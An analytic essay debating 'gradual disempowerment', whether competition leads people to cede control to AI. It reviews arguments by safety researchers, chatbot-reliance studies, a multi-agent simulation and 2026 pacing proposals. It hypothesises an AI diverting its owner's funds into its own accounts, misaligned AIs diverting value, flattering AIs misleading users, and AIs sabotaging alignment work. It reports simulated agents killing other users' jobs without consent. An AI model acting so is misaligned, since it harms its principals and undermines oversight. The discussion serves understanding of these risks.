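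If AIs earn more when people leave them alone, competition will reward delegation, as Mowshowitz says. But the person who sets up a fund and delegates it to AIs still owns it. Davidson says he could compete by letting his AIs make him as much money as possible without oversight, and he doesn't see why competition would push towards AIs owning the capital.

For the money to leave human control, the AI has to divert some of it. Suppose the AI moves a twelfth of the delegated fund each year into accounts that it controls, which also earn 20%. The owner's remaining money then grows by 10% a year, exactly as fast as the supervised fund. After 20 years, the AI's accounts hold about 82% of the money. Because the owner is still no worse off than a cautious rival, competition would not drive out owners who tolerate even this much diversion, which helps Mowshowitz's case.

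But the arithmetic doesn't explain why any money would pass from owners to AIs. An AI that did what its owner wanted would not take the money, and the law doesn't currently let an AI own anything. Mowshowitz's argument requires owners to give control away or lose the ability to take it back, and higher returns alone don't show that either would happen.

### How much judgement people already hand over

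There is some evidence on how readily individuals defer to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and the other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, are also authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead a person astray in one of three ways:

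- **Beliefs:** the chatbot confirms a delusion, for example, or invents facts.
- **Value judgements:** the user relies on it to decide what is right or who is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner, and sends the chatbot's words unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message ("it wasn't me"). They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. They regard the figures as a likely minimum, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

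Two other findings fit Mowshowitz's view that people will give up control willingly. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

The study covers one company's product for one week, and the researchers could not track individuals across conversations. Claude models did the rating. More than 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a scale with only four levels, from "none" to "severe".

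The study also doesn't measure control over institutions. Someone who lets a chatbot write her love letters can still vote, resign or sell her shares, and a company could replace all its programmers without producing any conversation that the researchers would flag. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, at about 8%. Software development, which made up about 40% of use, had a rate below 1%, yet it is one of the first places where the economic mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* would show up. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss of influence in that paper as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. They suggest, but did not test, that teams of people and AIs might first outcompete people working alone, and that important work could then drift from human values if the people in those teams deferred too much.

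Dependence looks more common in self-reports. In a May 2026 survey for Elon University, 39% of American chatbot users thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026).

AI use at work is widespread but mostly light. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In November, Kemp reported for Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. People with more authority use AI more. In the second quarter, Gallup (2026) found that 51% of leaders were frequent users, compared with 26% of employees who managed nobody.

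These figures measure how often people use AI, not what they let it decide. A manager who has AI tidy her emails every morning counts as a daily user, and so does one who approves whatever it recommends each day. Gallup also surveys only employed people, so if a firm replaced a whole department with AI, the dismissed workers would drop out of the figures until they found other jobs.

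## Would aligned AI and cooperation prevent it?

Like Mowshowitz, several AI safety researchers expect people to hand most of their work and many of their decisions to AI, but they doubt that everyone would lose power as a result. If an AI does what its user wants, the user can tell it to protect her interests. The researchers think at least some people will do this, but they worry that those people might be few.

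### Asking an AI how to stay in charge

One commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued that gradual disempowerment is the sort of problem corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI, in the usual sense, lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off, without resisting or deceiving them. The commenter meant a stronger version, in which the AI acts as part of its user rather than as a separate agent. Using it would be like having prosthetic legs, while using an independent AI would be more like having somebody carry you around. The commenter admitted that nobody yet has a technical plan for building the kind of AI they described.

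Corrigibility would weaken Mowshowitz's seventh claim, that competition will push AIs out of their owners' control. He tends to treat an unsupervised AI as an uncontrolled one, but a corrigible AI could run a company for a year without consulting its owner and still stop when she told it to. Interfering might put her at a competitive disadvantage, but it's less obvious why keeping the ability to interfere would. She would have trouble knowing when to step in, though, since she might no longer understand the business.

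Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the commenter, and his own argument assumes only that AIs can be aligned to their users without performing much worse. Powerful people generally want to stay powerful. Before a board member or a minister accepts a new way of running things, she can ask an AI whether it would leave her with any say, and if the answer is no, she can choose something else. She can do this out of self-interest, without cooperating with anyone. Greenblatt is happy for AIs to make nearly all the decisions, because he thinks what matters is who gets to spend the profits. He can imagine much of the public being deluded about what was going on, but he doesn't believe that the people at the top would let their own organisations delude them without ever asking for advice.

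Mowshowitz worries about people using AI to seize power, and he finds it plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during a very fast transition, even without misalignment. He thinks a small group who kept control could easily afford to keep everyone else alive, since feeding all humans costs around 1% of GDP, but he doesn't think the typical person should find that reassuring. He called his argument far from airtight, and he hadn't read the paper in detail.

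A critic answered Greenblatt by imagining two competing groups. The first tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must be sure to stay in charge. The critic expected the first group to win and its humans to lose power anyway. Greenblatt asked why only one group should survive. He thought they really disagreed about whether the "alignment tax", the performance people give up to keep an AI aligned, is a one-time or permanent loss.

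In the previous section's example of two investment funds, the cautious owner's fund grew more slowly every year, leaving her with about 15% of their combined wealth after 20 years. Suppose instead that she lost one year's growth while she made sure her AI was aligned, and then earned 20% a year like her rival. Her share would fall to about 45% and stay there. So Greenblatt's argument can still hold if alignment causes a large one-time loss, but even a modest permanent reduction in growth would gradually undermine it.

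### A story in which everybody loses

Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, also thinks power concentration is the better-supported prediction. He accepted that shareholders have little idea what their companies are doing, but pointed out that the companies still work largely for the shareholders' benefit. He asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AIs whose values no human shares, while the remaining people slowly starve. He wanted the story to explain how the shareholders lost their purchasing power, and what stopped a politician from winning an election by pointing out that "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods".

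These are good questions, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't answer them because it describes pressures rather than a sequence of events. Roger also listed conditions that he thought protected people. One of the paper's authors replied that the most important condition was AIs' lack of legal rights, and that he expected it to be the first to fail. If AIs could own property, they would become rivals to shareholders, though someone would still have to pass a law allowing it.

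Tom Davidson, though a sceptic, made one of the more detailed attempts to describe how gradual disempowerment could happen. He starts *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by assuming that a few states and companies lead in AI and that dozens of people control them. If these people had solved alignment, truthful superintelligent assistants could warn them of what was coming. The people in control would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson couldn't see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI labs would all lose power.

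Davidson guesses that total disempowerment despite alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no absolute probabilities, and he describes his notes as very rough, the product of a couple of days' work.

He then argued the other side, starting with a story in which the AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. About 20 leading companies compete across several rival blocs, and to keep up, people have to use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value to ends that are worthless to humans. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as successionism, the view that AIs ought to inherit the future. Governments can't agree to stop, because neither side's AI can check that the other side's AI will keep a promise. It would have to inspect the other AI's training data and code, and no country will give that access to a foreign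 AI that nobody has inspected.

In the second story, developers know how to align AI but don't sell aligned AI, because customers prefer flattery and truthful AIs make the companies look bad. Eventually the companies deny even to themselves that their products mislead people, so their own leaders have no truthful AI to consult.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. The second story answers part of Roger's challenge, since it explains how the people in charge might fail to notice. It's weaker on how shareholders lose their money, and Davidson objects that employees would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for their own use. The first story explains the money better, but only by dropping the assumption that the AIs are aligned. He also doubts that the mild misalignment it needs would last, because millions of AIs could spend years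 working on alignment. They would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which is the older worry about AI takeover.

### Whom the AI would serve

Kulveit rejects Davidson's picture of a few dozen people in control. He thinks a president or chief executive is often closer to a servant of the institution than its master, and that the institution's AIs would serve it too. If the US government's AIs are loyal to the state in general, he argues, officials will end up rubber-stamping decisions and no human will have real power. If they are loyal to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and the citizens to fight.

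Davidson asked why officeholders wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect the people, as the state is formally supposed to. Kulveit's choice seems to leave out how civil services already work. Officials take lawful orders from whoever holds an office, and courts and legislatures limit those orders. AIs could follow the same rules, and officeholders would then keep power as long as they could change the AIs' instructions.

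But nobody may be responsible for changing them. One reply to Greenblatt imagined an AI that politely tells its user she is on course for disempowerment and that avoiding it would take massive government reform. The AI says it can't advise her on that because destabilising the government is illegal, and offers her mental health advice instead. Such an AI is honest and obedient, but it wouldn't serve the purpose Greenblatt has in mind.

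Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, raised a different difficulty, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom that they lack. Some people would rather not disturb the status quo or question a cherished belief, and an AI that respects this does what they want even if they end up miserable or dead. A developer could build an AI that pushes its users towards wiser choices, but then the AI would be steering them, and it would be unclear whether they were still in control. Byrnes was arguing with himself and reached no firm conclusion.

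People who ignore good advice needn't ruin things for those who take it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, people with aligned AIs can copy it. One commenter applied this to Byrnes's problem, arguing that if only 1% of people listened to their AIs, humans might lose 99% of their influence over the future, but the loss would then stop.

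AI advice works for holding on to wealth, but less well for making agreements. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty against cutting corners on oversight and the other half think the idea is stupid, everyone still has to compete with the second half. So Greenblatt has a stronger case for saying that somebody would keep power than he would have for saying that AI advice could stop the competition.

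### Do collective problems get easier?

Duvenaud grants that user alignment might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, depending on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to be the first to commit to positions they can't back down from. The less sophisticated ones might also refuse any complicated deal for fear that their side would eventually lose its power.

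He also offered a version of the monkey comparison in which some of the monkeys have perfectly aligned human representatives. The monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans do all the important business. Their representatives see the danger but can't make money as fast as humans who work for themselves, and they gradually become a small, weak constituency. The monkeys, even those with index funds, still end up selling the forest and going broke paying rent.

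Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran simulations that bear on Duvenaud's question. They compared one AI agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals and shared something scarce. Researchers split a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers queued to merge code before a deadline, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends or travellers placed a group order or booking. There were 77 scenarios, and the experimenters normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five models. These are the average results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could send each other messages:

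| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the group orders, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

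Much of the trouble looked like poor teamwork. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents placing group orders often checked out before reading the message that contained the request. There was some aggression as well. In the computing task, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. (Another Claude model judged consent, and nobody checked its judgements against a human's.)

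The teams did much better with the right rules. In the clinic, giving every agent three instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent. In the computing task, teams of four and eight also outperformed the single agent when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value.

The study supports both sides a little. Separate agents that each serve their own user can produce a bad result for the group without being told to, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. But if a few sentences of instruction can fix the problem, it isn't a deep one. However, the experimenters could impose those instructions on every agent, and nobody can do that to rival governments. Paliskara and colleagues similarly say that one can't assume shared workspaces will have leads or added guidance. A political equivalent of the single agent that serves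 everybody would also raise a problem, because whoever controlled it would hold the concentrated power that Greenblatt and Roger worry about.

The results are ambiguous on Duvenaud's question. Opus 5 is the stronger of the two Claude models in the table. In the computing task, its teams achieved 47% of what its single agent did, compared with 38% for Sonnet 5, so the stronger agents lost proportionally less by working separately. In the clinic, the order reversed, with 84% for Opus 5 and 88% for Sonnet 5. A few models from one year can't show what happens when everybody's agent is far smarter than a person. These agents also didn't face anything like an arms race, where each side understands the other perfectly and still can't trust it. Simulations could test that situation by giving every side stronger models while keeping the conflict the same.

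### Leaving it to a superintelligence

Mowshowitz's fallback is to solve alignment first and then ask an aligned superintelligence how to prevent gradual disempowerment, which sounds a lot like Greenblatt's argument. He dislikes the similar idea of having AI solve alignment, because it means trusting an AI before anyone knows it is trustworthy. That objection doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, which would come after alignment is solved. He says the fallback "could work", though he wouldn't want it as the first plan.

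Mowshowitz warns that people may already have taken steps they can't undo. For example, if developers have made AGI or ASI generally available, the best answer may no longer be possible. Some remedies also take time to prepare, so he wants people to work on the problem now.

The fallback therefore works best if few people have superintelligence when they ask the question. In the decentralised world of Mowshowitz's baseline, each AI would answer for its own user, and Duvenaud's problem would return. A government or company with the only superintelligence could act on the answer, but everyone else would have to trust it to do so. Mowshowitz doesn't discuss this trade-off, although his plan depends on it.

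Davidson, by contrast, suggests putting off most of the work on gradual disempowerment. He expects it to unfold slowly, and thinks that by the time it began to hurt, people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He considers work on takeovers and coups urgent because they may become obvious only when it is too late to resist.

He is probably right that much of the research would be easier later. But he assumes that people will still be able to act on what they learn, and the paper's central claim is that this ability declines in the meantime. Duvenaud told Wiblin that societies need better forecasting, governance and coordination before it becomes obvious that human judgement adds nothing and people lose their de facto power. Waiting makes more sense for technical puzzles than for laws and institutions, which might be harder to change once people have lost their leverage.

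### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the public would react long before then. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and protesters have held hunger strikes against its development. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause.

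This is a gap in the paper, which mentions revolt mainly to explain how an automated security force might prevent it. But Jedlička's examples show only that people resist, not that resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Luddites also lived in an economy that still needed workers.

Duvenaud expects resistance too, and thinks it could speed up the loss of political freedom. States can tolerate people blocking roads while most of the population has a job to go to. If 30% or 40% had nothing but free time, he thinks a state that allowed protest as it does today would collapse, so it would restrict protest. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to slow automation. His argument is weakest for the early years, when strikes still hurt and voters can see what is coming. If Jedlička is right that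 expectation alone can mobilise people, it would matter most in those years.

### The attempts to slow down

Mowshowitz argues that if countries can't agree to pause AI development, they can't hope to restrain its use. But limits on use can attract support that limits on development don't, because workers notice when an employer replaces them with AI but may never hear about a training run. Hollywood writers, for example, won contract terms on AI while the labs kept developing it. Mowshowitz could fairly reply that one industry's contract is much narrower than a general limit on use.

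His February 2025 premise that holding off on ASI did not seem to be an option also looks less certain now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They acknowledged that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow down together don't exist yet.

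In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

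On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also came close to conceding the point that Mowshowitz had struggled to get across. Even if AI is perfectly aligned, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

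None of these proposals requires anyone to slow down. The employees made a request, Amodei's law is only an outline, Anthropic can drop its waiting period, and OpenAI's limits depend on rivals agreeing to them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz backs Amodei's main legislative ideas as a minimum but calls the safety standard Anthropic is racing towards "woefully inadequate". Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and a serious attempt at an international deal.

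The proposals also mostly address how quickly AI improves, but gradual disempowerment depends on what people let it do. More time would help if governments used it to decide which powers to keep in human hands. But while a company waits 90 days for a better model, it can keep replacing staff with the one it already has.
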